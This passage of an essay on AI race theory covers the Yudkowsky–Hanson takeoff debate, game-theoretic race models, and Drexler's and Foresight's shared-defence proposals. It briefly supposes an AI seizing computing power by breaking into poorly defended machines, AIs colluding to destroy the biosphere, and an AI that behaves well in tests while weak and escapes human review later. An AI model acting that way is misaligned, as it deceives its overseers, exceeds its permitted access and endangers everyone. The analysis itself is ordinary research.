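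### Why Yudkowsky thought AI would be worse

Yudkowsky did not expect the upload race to happen, because he thought somebody would first use such powerful computers to create an unfriendly AI by brute force. But he used the case to explain how AI would differ. This debate is good evidence of a transfer because he took a conclusion about one technology and said what would change when he applied it to the other.

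Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own design could improve the mind doing the research, whereas a factory improves only production. He also thought a 2008 desktop might already be enough for a mind roughly as capable as a person's. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while the processors of the time took some two billion steps a second, so he suspected that people did not know how to use their computers for thinking.

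Even a mediocre AI might speed up suddenly by getting more computers. Yudkowsky imagined one that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gets ten thousand times the computing power by renting machines or breaking into poorly defended ones across the internet. Even if this made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement to its code would run on all the new machines.

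Yudkowsky expected larger gaps between AI projects than between nanotechnology projects, because he thought progress in AI depended more on insights that one team might have and others lack. He also thought AI projects would find it harder to share what their systems learned. Two AIs with different designs might both learn to recognise an apple, but each would store the concept in a form the other could not use. He thought sharing would probably keep competitors in nanotechnology roughly level, while in AI one competitor could probably pull ahead even if everyone had shared until the day before.

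Yudkowsky's last reason does not depend on who wins. Several AIs might advance together by trading improvements that nobody could install in a human brain, then come to terms among themselves and destroy the biosphere, so a close race would not have reassured him. Hanson asked whether the main problem was how the winners of a race would treat the losers, or whether the AI would turn on its makers. Yudkowsky chose the latter "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

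### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson also expected a great acceleration. He thought historical trends suggested that, sometime in the next century, the economy would shift over several years to growing 100 to 1,000 times faster. Instead of doubling every fifteen years, it would double every eight weeks at the low end of that range, or every five or six days at the high end. But he doubted that one project would get there alone.

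Hanson drew on the great transitions of the past. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its earliest competitors, but the gains from farming and industry were much less lopsided because by then people could copy one another's methods. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were the wrong precedents. He pointed to the human brain, which left chimpanzees far behind because they could not copy language or hire human toolmakers. Whether rivals can copy the leader is therefore a better guide to whether one project could outrun the world than the size of its invention, and companies routinely copy each other.

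Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (December 2008) argued that even advanced nanotechnology need not make production local. A plant's output tends to grow with its volume, but the cost of its machinery grows with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output therefore costs about four times as much to equip, or half as much per item. Large plants near their raw materials might remain cheaper than a factory in every home. Yudkowsky objected that ordinary computers had their own general-purpose processors and did not send hard tasks to distant specialised ones. That was reasonable in 2008, but AI users now send their hardest tasks to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

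Hanson separated an AI system's architecture, its few most basic design choices, from its content, everything it has learned or that people have built into it. If developers shared standards and improved their systems mostly by adding content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one company leaving the others behind. A lone project could pull far ahead only if architecture mattered most and powerful insights came one after another. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times. He thought even this was nowhere near enough, because it would let a team of ten do the work of only ten million people in a world with billions of workers.

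Hanson also worried about the effect of the argument itself. In "Total Tech Wars" he wrote that people can treat any large technology as a war for survival, and that once one powerful group does so, others may have to follow. He thought governments had wasted a lot of money on races they could not win, and that they exaggerated first-mover advantage, the benefit of getting a technology first. Yudkowsky disliked Hanson's phrase and answered that these technologies were naturally winner-take-all. But he also thought expectations could decide the outcome for a technology like nanotechnology, where sharing keeps competitors level and secrecy lets one pull ahead. Hanson's warning therefore applies fully to the nanotechnology race that Drexler and Gubrud feared.

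He proposed that projects exchange information, adopt common standards and buy shares in each other, so that each would gain something if another won. He also proposed that developers carry insurance against the harm their AIs might do, much as Joy had suggested for nanotechnology.

### AI developers in 2026

AI's physical supply chain resembles the computer industry's, not a molecular factory's. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Google designs its own AI chips but still needs someone else to make them. A company that doubles the efficiency of its software still has to wait for the same chip factories and power stations as its competitors.

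Dependence on suppliers does not always keep rivals level. A government that controls a supplier can widen a gap by restricting sales. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Hanson's argument applies best to companies that can all buy from the same suppliers.

At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar ability, and the best Chinese developers are months behind them. Hanson's reasons explain much of why these gaps are small. The companies hire one another's staff and read the same research, and most of their models are variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while competing with it, which is the kind of shared stake Hanson recommended.

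Neither man foresaw how developers would build today's AI models. Hanson was right that an AI would need to absorb a large part of what people had already written and learned. But he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture, which is much closer to how today's models work than Cyc, a project he admired that entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky, who wanted nothing to do with neural networks in his own work, expected deep insights to matter most and ordinary computers to be enough. In practice, the best models have needed enormous data centres, so the first team with a clever idea could not build one on a desktop computer. Some of the abundant hardware that worried him does exist, though, because the chips used for months to train a model can then run many thousands of copies of it at once.

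Research is where AI has moved towards Yudkowsky's scenario. In *Foom Update*, several years ago, Hanson saw little reason to change his mind because recent systems had done "basically zero" self-improvement, but that evidence is out of date. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. These companies also use stronger models internally than any they sell, which is a little like UberTool, although they earn their money by selling tools to everyone, including one another.

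The value of a short lead now depends on how much AI can speed up research while chips are limited. Suppose better software doubles a company's capability every six months and its nearest rival is three months behind. At a constant pace, the company is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, the leader makes thirty months of progress in the three months before its rival gets the same speedup, and is by then 32 times as capable. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, AI might only double the pace, and the leader would be twice as capable.

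The size of the companies also weakens Hanson's calculation about twenty insights. If a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the world, as estimated in Grace's discussion, a company spending $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain, or fewer than eight doublings. No company has come near that, and rivals have so far copied each advance before it could compound for long. But copying takes time, and a few months of delay will set a rival back further if AI makes research much faster.

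## Race models, 2009 to 2016: how competition lowers safety

Hanson's argument that rival projects would stay close together eased the fear that a single project would conquer the rest, but not the worry that close rivals would cut their precautions. Between 2009 and 2016, Carl Shulman, Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom developed that worry into a theory of AI races. Drexler and Gubrud had mostly feared that a race would end in war, whereas in the new theory it ends in an accident because the winning team cut its precautions to get there first.

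### Speed against supervision

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute, examined how far regulating AI is comparable to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Some writers wanted governments to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to the failure to prevent nuclear proliferation.

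In an abstract titled "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", Shulman and Armstrong considered the runaway progress that might follow once AI systems design their own successors. They expected such an intelligence explosion to make a race nearly winner-take-all, as Drexler had expected of assemblers. They added the danger of developing the technology, as opposed to using it. The Manhattan Project's scientists had put the risk of igniting the atmosphere very low, so nuclear history shows little about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious chance of killing everyone. Leaders might face that choice with AI. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the winner would collect most of the benefit. A government with 4 percent of the world's population that counted only its own citizens would ignore 96 percent of the deaths it risked.

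Speed would conflict with safety in several ways. More computing power would let an AI think faster or run as many copies, and either way people could not follow its work in detail. If one reviewer can check eight AI researchers, a million of them need 125,000 reviewers, so a project in a hurry would leave most of the work unread. An AI working at that pace would have to make many kinds of decision by itself, so its behaviour would be harder to predict. An AI that behaved well in tests while it was weak might cause great harm later. Competition would also make the governments most optimistic about the risk the most likely to take the lead.

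Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from nuclear treaties, because deterrence still protects a country when its neighbour acquires nuclear weapons, whereas a single intelligence explosion would endanger every state. They also thought an AI treaty would be harder to reach and enforce, partly because governments would not want to give up the benefits and inspectors would struggle to find hidden work, the same reasons Drexler gave in 1986 against a ban. A state that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish. Inspection looks somewhat easier now, because training the best models takes enormous data centres, but inspectors still could not detect a better algorithm.

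Shulman and Armstrong cite neither Drexler nor Gubrud and take their precedents from nuclear history, so the resemblance does not show that they drew on the nanotechnology debate. Their proposal is nonetheless close to Drexler's idea of a leading force. They suggested that if early AI systems gave one power a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, it could use those systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" afterwards, but the world would then take the first and least understood step at racing speed.

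### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains a mathematical model of the kind promised in the abstract. It began as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The paper calls e enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

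Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − D. It compares two expected payoffs:

- if it overtakes, about s − D, the chance that its own AI works;
- if it lets the leader win, s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to the follower.

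Overtaking pays if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants s as high as possible, since s is its own chance of success, but any safety above D/e would tempt the follower past it. It therefore chooses

s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could drop to just under 0.4 and win. The follower would prefer this because a 40 percent chance of its own success is worth 0.4 to it, while a 60 percent chance of the leader's success is worth only 0.3. The leader would have to keep cutting its safety until it reached 0.4, where the follower gets 0.2 whether or not it undercuts the leader. With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. These results match the paper's formula.

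No team in this model attacks another, but e can represent the old fear of conquest. Someone who accepted Drexler's warning that a one-day lag could be fatal would put e near 1, while at e = 0.2 the same narrow lead would be enough for complete safety. The formula also makes precise Drexler's advice that the democracies keep a large enough lead to be cautious. This does not show that the idea came from Drexler. Armstrong and colleagues say they designed the model for AI and that it suits other technology races, but they never mention nanotechnology. Bostrom had written about races in both technologies, which is very weak evidence of a link, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 against having many competing projects. Influence from that circle is likely, but no document establishes it.

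### More teams and more information

To get average risks, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on precautions, and the race is safer. They then vary how much the teams know. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
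|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by taking risks. If two such teams have e = 0.5 and take full precautions, a team that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5, so it gains 0.025. But it also loses 0.1 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an average loss of 0.05, which is more than it gains. With five teams, it would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so the average loss falls to 0.02 and cutting safety leaves it better off. Teams that know everyone's capability take the most risk when two of them are close.

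There are exceptions. If skill counts for little and the teams are not bitter rivals, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because a weak team that skimps on safety is unlikely to beat a large field. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

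Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety gives a team little advantage. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a complete merger, in which a United Nations agency would build the world's only AGI and states would contribute as they do to the International Space Station.

Another remedy is to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by AI companies to share extraordinary profits. Suppose enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the winner must give the loser 40 percent of the prize, the loser gets two-thirds as much as the winner, so e falls to one-third and the chance of disaster to 40 percent. Hanson's proposal that projects buy shares in one another relies on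 the same effect. Neither remedy would reassure a government that fears domination more than lost income. Such a government would also have to trust a winner strong enough to break its promise.

### Luck, laggards and the price of safety

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck, which matters less as a number m, which they call decisiveness, increases. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 98 percent of the time if m is 20, but only 60 percent of the time if m is 2. When m is extremely large, their formula for the leader becomes D/e again.

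A close race is much less dangerous when luck affects the outcome, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams with any enmity abandon all precautions. Under the assumptions of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two equal states with e = 1 choose a safety of 2/m, where a lower m means luck matters more. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 percent when m is 20, 50 percent when m is 4 and zero when m is 2. Luck also weakens the case for keeping states ignorant of each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering a close rival unless a small lead nearly decides the race.

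Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. American planners in the late 1950s believed Soviet boasts about missile production and rushed to build their own missiles. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours. These cases show that secrecy can cause a race or prevent one, but they provide little evidence about precautions, which the model describes.

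In the 2013 formula, a narrower gap between rivals always makes the race less safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states can wait and learn before deploying a technology. They found that a bitter enemy close behind the leader may gamble on an unsafe version, so the shared risk falls if that enemy catches up. They also found that making a technology safer can have little effect, or even raise the risk, because states respond by deploying riskier versions of it.

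Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and spend the rest on precautions. A subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its competitors often makes disaster more likely, so backing the most responsible company may not make AI safer. Cheaper computing can also increase the risk if safety gets much harder as systems improve. In one example, a developer that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 0.7 in that case, and by 1.4 if safety gets only slightly harder.

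The results also depend on who suffers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves, so a large enough risk can deter them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a disaster that hits everyone. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy an AI that has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a company deploys first with the same risk, it faces the same 30 percent chance and might also win the prize. The catastrophe would be equally bad either way, so its size cancels out and doesn't deter the company from racing. This holds only if somebody will deploy anyway and nobody can deploy more safely. If a company's restraint gives the others even a modest reason to wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

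### What the evidence supports

Most of these models assume that skimping on precautions makes a team both faster and more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that they would "simply assume" that less care means more danger, and they built the gain in speed into the definition of the score. Their model therefore shows how far precautions would fall if the assumption is true, but it cannot show that it is true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) nevertheless lists Armstrong and colleagues among the writers who have argued for the assumption, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites them in its case that racing would leave less time for safety research.

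The assumption is probably only partly true. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI Arms Race*, likewise argued that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all. Close rivals therefore have a reason to stay careful when customers can see that a product is unsafe. Customer demand protects much less against the failure Shulman and Armstrong described, which appears only once a system has become very capable.

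Evidence from inside the companies is mostly testimony. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that several prominent safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 and complained that release dates were taking precedence over safety. Their complaints are consistent with a race to the bottom, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample, and a company without rivals might also rush releases to make money.

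*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three companies. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power that each spends on making AI more capable would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing down, would lower the chance only to 54 percent.

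Gan took the inputs of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the companies' desire to finish first at whatever strength would make them choose that speed. The model therefore does not show that companies race, only that if they do move this fast, most of their motive must be competition for the prize, because impatience and indifference to harm suffered by others are too weak to explain it.

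Gan also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about openness, arguing that if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close gives a company a reason to hurry, but a company that can copy everything its rival knows gains nothing by hurrying. Real companies publish late and keep much to themselves, so they are closer to the dangerous case, in which companies hurry.

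Restraint by one company achieves much less in Gan's model because its rivals slow down only part of the way. This weakens the case for voluntary promises such as the "Race Avoidance" principle, which asked teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discussed that principle. Gan's result also supports Legg's criticism of Yudkowsky.

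### The hazard of race talk

If governments race because they believe the stakes are enormous, people who describe the stakes may be encouraging them. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, credited this worry to a friend. The friend thought that governments might take the stakes seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time to make AI safe. Tomasik considered campaigning for international cooperation without saying why.

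He decided that discussion was not too risky. Films had already made powerful AI familiar, so the basic idea was hard to contain. Governments could not design inspections for a technology they did not understand, and the danger of a race made the case for global institutions much more persuasive. He had rarely heard anyone criticise analysts for discussing arms races in public, although he admitted that people who disapproved would tend to keep quiet. He also argued that governments would be more likely to cooperate if they thought about the problem decades ahead, because they would lose little by waiting for negotiations.

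The first of these replies has some support. The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the government would not stop AI, because a foreign power would then build it first. Drexler had made the same argument in 1986, and military people evidently found it obvious. The reply about acting decades ahead was sound in 2013, but it is much weaker now that companies think they are close.

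When Tomasik posted the essay on the LessWrong forum, where the discussion is titled *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a commenter asked whether he had published the idea even though the main open question was whether to do so. He replied that he had first asked in two private conversations and that the consensus was to publish.

The 2013 model suggests that the effect depends on what people hear. If they hear that the winner will rule the world, enmity between teams (e) rises. For a leader with a lead of 0.2, raising e from 0.2 to 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.2. If they hear that a hurried AI could kill the winner too, teams that underestimated the danger have a reason to take more care. Governments can easily remember only the first message. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recounts that both critics and supporters of military AI adopted the phrase "AI arms race", and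 that in 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer of weapons used similar words to warn against falling behind China.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that describing AI development as a race is risky whether or not a race exists, and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published an anthology with the same aim. Drexler's warnings about nanotechnology did not start a race, but governments could ignore him because of doubts that the technology was feasible, and those doubts no longer apply to AI.

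Tomasik's essay is also the clearest documented case in this literature of a writer applying nanotechnology race arguments to AI. The essay, which he revised until 2016, has a section on nanotechnology that quotes Gubrud's call for a single security system and cites Treder and Altmann. He thought robotic and nanotechnological weapons might be better analogies for AI than nuclear weapons, because states could build them more secretly and aim them more precisely. He drew on Gubrud, Treder and Altmann for the problems of trust, inspection and surprise attack, but cited *Racing to the Precipice* for the danger of skimping on safety.

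War was still part of the argument. In the LessWrong discussion, the economist James Miller posted passages from his book *Singularity Rising* containing imagined orders from an American president. In one, the Chinese are about to switch on an AI that has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and American spies cannot find it. The president orders an attack with a thousand hydrogen bombs so that the American team can spend another ten years making its own AI safe. Here the fear of an accident becomes a reason to strike first. Bostrom had similarly defended force against a country that built assemblers because he feared a careless laboratory. Armstrong and colleagues left attacks out of their model, in which a race is safest when one team has a large lead. A frightened rival might respond to such a lead by attacking.

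## Drexler and the Foresight Institute on AI: shared defence in place of one leader

Drexler once wanted the democracies to lead in nanotechnology so that they could build defences before anyone challenged them. He now argues that no country can count on winning an AI race, and that a country that seemed certain to win might provoke a nuclear attack. People at the Foresight Institute object to a single leader mainly because it might abuse its power or lose it to somebody worse. Like Drexler, they want rival powers to build defences together and check one another.

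### Why Foresight distrusts a single controller

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make the institute's fullest case in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written in about 2017. Mark Miller is a computer scientist who wrote with Drexler in the 1980s, and Allison Duettmann is now Foresight's president. The three argued against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who expected one AI to gain control of the world and therefore wanted its makers to give it the right goal.

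Peterson and colleagues thought this would force programmers to settle, before a deadline, what people ought to want, a question philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. They also thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had repeated an old mistake. Political thinkers long asked who should rule, and made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Peterson and colleagues argued that if programmers can control the first powerful AI well enough to choose its goal, they can also stop it from taking over and spread the technology among many owners who keep one another in check.

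They regard civilisation as an existing superintelligence, in which companies, states and billions of people together solve problems that no individual could. Civilisation has no goal of its own, but people mostly trade and cooperate when both sides expect to benefit, so it tends to develop in ways that suit them. They argue that new AIs should join it as further participants, working for different owners. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose drafters set ambitious people against one another to prevent tyranny, rather than trying to design an ideal government.

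The argument is weakest where it moves from controlling one AI to spreading many. A laboratory that can control its own AI cannot make a hundred other owners control theirs, and Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001 that one of many AIs would eventually attack the rest. The Constitution is also an awkward precedent, because it balanced politicians inside a country with one army and one supreme court, and rival states share neither.

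Peterson and colleagues themselves saw another gap. They argued that civilisation serves people as long as they have something to offer, and that human labour would be worth little once AI did every job better. They therefore revived "Inheritance Day", a proposal from *Engines of Creation* to divide the unclaimed resources of space equally among everyone alive on a chosen day. Trustees would release most of each share gradually, so that people could learn to manage it. The shares would have value only if somebody could stop whoever reached space first from taking them.

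### A shield with many owners

Protection would come from Drexler's active shield, which he had expected the leading force to build. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of an online book, instead proposes dividing the shield among many powers. This is meant to avoid both weapons so cheap that a few people can kill everyone and a world government strong enough to prevent this. Such a government would attract the people who most want power, and a well-meaning ruler would be a target for extortion. The chapter also borrows Hanson's argument that if a single world government destroyed itself, no other power would be left to carry on. Even trying to set up such a government could start a war, because nuclear states might attack to avoid being subjugated.

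The shield would first have to find threats. A laboratory could make a dangerous molecular machine with the same equipment as a harmless one, so sensors would have to be almost everywhere. To keep this from becoming total surveillance, the sensors would encrypt their data, and software would reveal only what matched criteria everyone had agreed on beforehand. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. ThinThread is a discouraging precedent. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed this system, which kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency dropped it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a system without those protections.

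Someone must also decide what counts as a threat. Engineers can simulate molecular machines before anyone can build them, and Foresight wants to use this period, called design-ahead, to work out dangers and defences in public. Open review would catch mistakes that a secret agency might miss, but attackers would also learn what to build from a public account of what to look for.

Finally, machines belonging to different powers would act against an attacker, and against any part of the shield that broke the rules. The software would be open source so that each power could check it, and they would all switch the system on at the same time. Foresight suggests a modest first step, which is to put a recorder in every armed drone and make the footage public after perhaps twenty years.

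The other members can restrain a rogue only if together they are stronger than it. Among ten equal members, a rogue would face nine times its strength. If one member had 40 percent of the force and ten others had 6 percent each, seven of the ten would have to act together to outmatch it. Foresight accepts that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power before such a balance could exist. It also accepts that members could see a machine attack somebody but could not easily detect it leaking private data.

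The hardest problem is the transition to a shared defence. Whoever finished a working shield first could deploy it alone, and fear of this would give every other power a reason to attack before then. Peterson and colleagues had found no simple answer, and the later chapter has none either. It also warns that the shield could be "itself a permanent military takeover", but predicts that automated surveillance and enforcement will arrive anyway, in a worse form, if nobody tries to build a version with internal controls.

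That fear is reasonable, because Peterson and colleagues say the finished shield would hold "an effective monopoly of force". It would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, although no single member would own it. It also resembles the international security system that Gubrud proposed in 1997, but with machines doing much of the work of officials. Foresight objects only to one party holding a defensive monopoly.

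### Drexler's AI services

Drexler's own work on AI strategy began with the AI systems themselves. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he looked for safe ways to use superintelligent problem-solving. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. A superhuman translator, for example, might need to know a great deal about history and chemistry, but it would still only translate text and would have no use for long-term plans.

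Drexler argued that such services could bring runaway progress without any machine that rewrites itself. If AI can gradually speed up all human tasks, it can also speed up AI research, with the work spread across many laboratories and tools. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could accelerate its own development but, like Hanson, did not think this required a single mind.

This makes an AI less likely to become the leader itself, but people could still use AI services to dominate others. Drexler acknowledged that these services could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage, help malicious people, and lead to strong centralisation. He hoped people would have powerful services before anyone built a dangerous autonomous agent, and would use that time to prepare defences. His 1986 plan also relied on a head start to build shields, but this head start is over rogue machines, so it offers no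 protection from a rival state with equally good services.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a summary of two years of essays that was online by January 2026, Drexler compares the safe use of AI to the way large organisations work. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and specialised systems carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets. No component has to be fully trustworthy, because others with opposing roles check it. But checks take time, and a company or army in a race will be tempted to remove them. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about when people would want autonomous agents, whether a few companies with very large models will dominate, or how his future might go badly wrong.

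### Sharing a thousandfold gain

Drexler's main argument against racing is that AI could make everyone so rich that nobody would need to fight over their share. He made it in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and in an essay of the same name (Drexler, 2024). The essay assumes that each doubling of a state's resources is worth about the same to it, so the value of having m times as much is the logarithm of m.

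Suppose two states each have half of the world's resources, AI multiplies the total by 1,000, and each state values an outcome at the natural logarithm of the factor by which its own resources grow. If they share equally, each ends up with 1,000 times what it has now, a value of 6.9. If one takes 90 percent, it ends up with 1,800 times as much, a value of 7.5. If a state that tries to take 90 percent and fails is left with what it has now, a value of 0, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 6.9/7.5, or 92 percent. If the total had grown by only half, the same attempt would be worthwhile at any chance above 41 percent.

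This result depends on what happens to the loser. If a state that failed still got 10 percent of the enlarged total, the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 73 percent, whether resources grew a thousandfold or not at all. Abundance therefore discourages conflict only if conflict would put the abundance at risk. Drexler acknowledges that his formula gives a larger share the same value at any scale. He replies that people judge gains from their current position, and that someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care much more about reaching $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He also concedes that the argument does not cover people who want power over others.

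Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, turned the choice between two great powers into a table of illustrative payoffs:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A state cooperates** | 95 for each | −100 for the state, 100 for the rival |
| **A state seeks domination** | 100 for the state, −100 for the rival | Somewhere between −100 and 100 for each |

By these numbers, a state would need a 97.5 percent chance of winning a race to do as well as it would under mutual cooperation. But the table is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If the rival cooperates, domination pays 100 instead of 95, and Drexler adds drily that his 95 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If the rival seeks domination, a gamble is better than a certain loss. Drexler proposes making domination impossible,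 with defences that no attack could beat and inspections that show nobody is preparing an attack. The prospect of wealth can make states want this arrangement, but only the defences would make it safe to join.

### What became of the leading force

Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can know it is ahead, because a rival may have made secret advances or stolen someone else's. The Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure for years when investigators discovered it in 2023. Certainty about who was ahead would be even more dangerous, because a nuclear power that saw itself losing might strike first. It might explode a warhead high above the coast to burn out data centres without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the retaliation would be no worse.

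In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) proposes that governments prepare for a late pivot, since he considers it unrealistic to ask them to stop competing now. When the danger became obvious, they would turn the industries built up by the arms race to producing defences, under mutual inspection. The state that understood this first could press the other to join by warning it where the race was heading. Drexler no longer relies on a leading force to keep everyone safe, but he still thinks a state's military strength would make such a warning harder to ignore.

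Drexler's essays on AI strategy never mention the leading force, so they do not explain why he came to favour shared defence instead. The change is somewhat smaller than it looks, because he already feared in 1986 that the Soviet Union might attack if it expected to lose. The Soviet collapse may have influenced him, as may his 1991 scenario of a race among friendly democracies in which shields came too late, but he credits neither. His writings on both technologies show that he applied the active shield first to nanotechnology and then to AI. The Foresight authors provide better evidence of the link between the two debates, because they cite *Engines of Creation* for the active shield, for design-ahead and for the idea that AI systems can control other AI systems.

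### Many chances for disaster

A single leader could in principle stop everyone else from building a catastrophic weapon, whereas a world of many capable powers has to defend against all of them. If somebody attempts a catastrophic attack ten times a year and the shared defences stop 99.9 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds over fifty years is about 39 percent.

Defences may also arrive late. Drexler predicts that AI will bring secure software first, then inspection technology, then great manufacturing capacity, then rapid deployment of new systems. Mass defences come last because they depend on all the rest, and the factories could make weapons before those defences are ready. He had expected the same dangerous interval with assemblers, but then he had looked to the leading force to get the world through it.

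Drexler answers that defence need not be cheaper than attack if defenders can build far more. If stopping a weapon costs ten times as much as making it, defenders who spend a hundred times as much as the attacker can still win. This argument is persuasive when the attackers are terrorists. Between equal powers, it holds only if both agree to build mostly defences and can check that the other has done so.

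In a footnote, Drexler also suggests that even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. He admits that this sounds dystopian, and hopes to limit the danger with rules about what the monitors may reveal and to whom. In 1986 he had rejected worldwide policing because he thought it about as dangerous as the threat. The version he now accepts would need the consent of every country with gene synthesis equipment, including those most likely to cheat.

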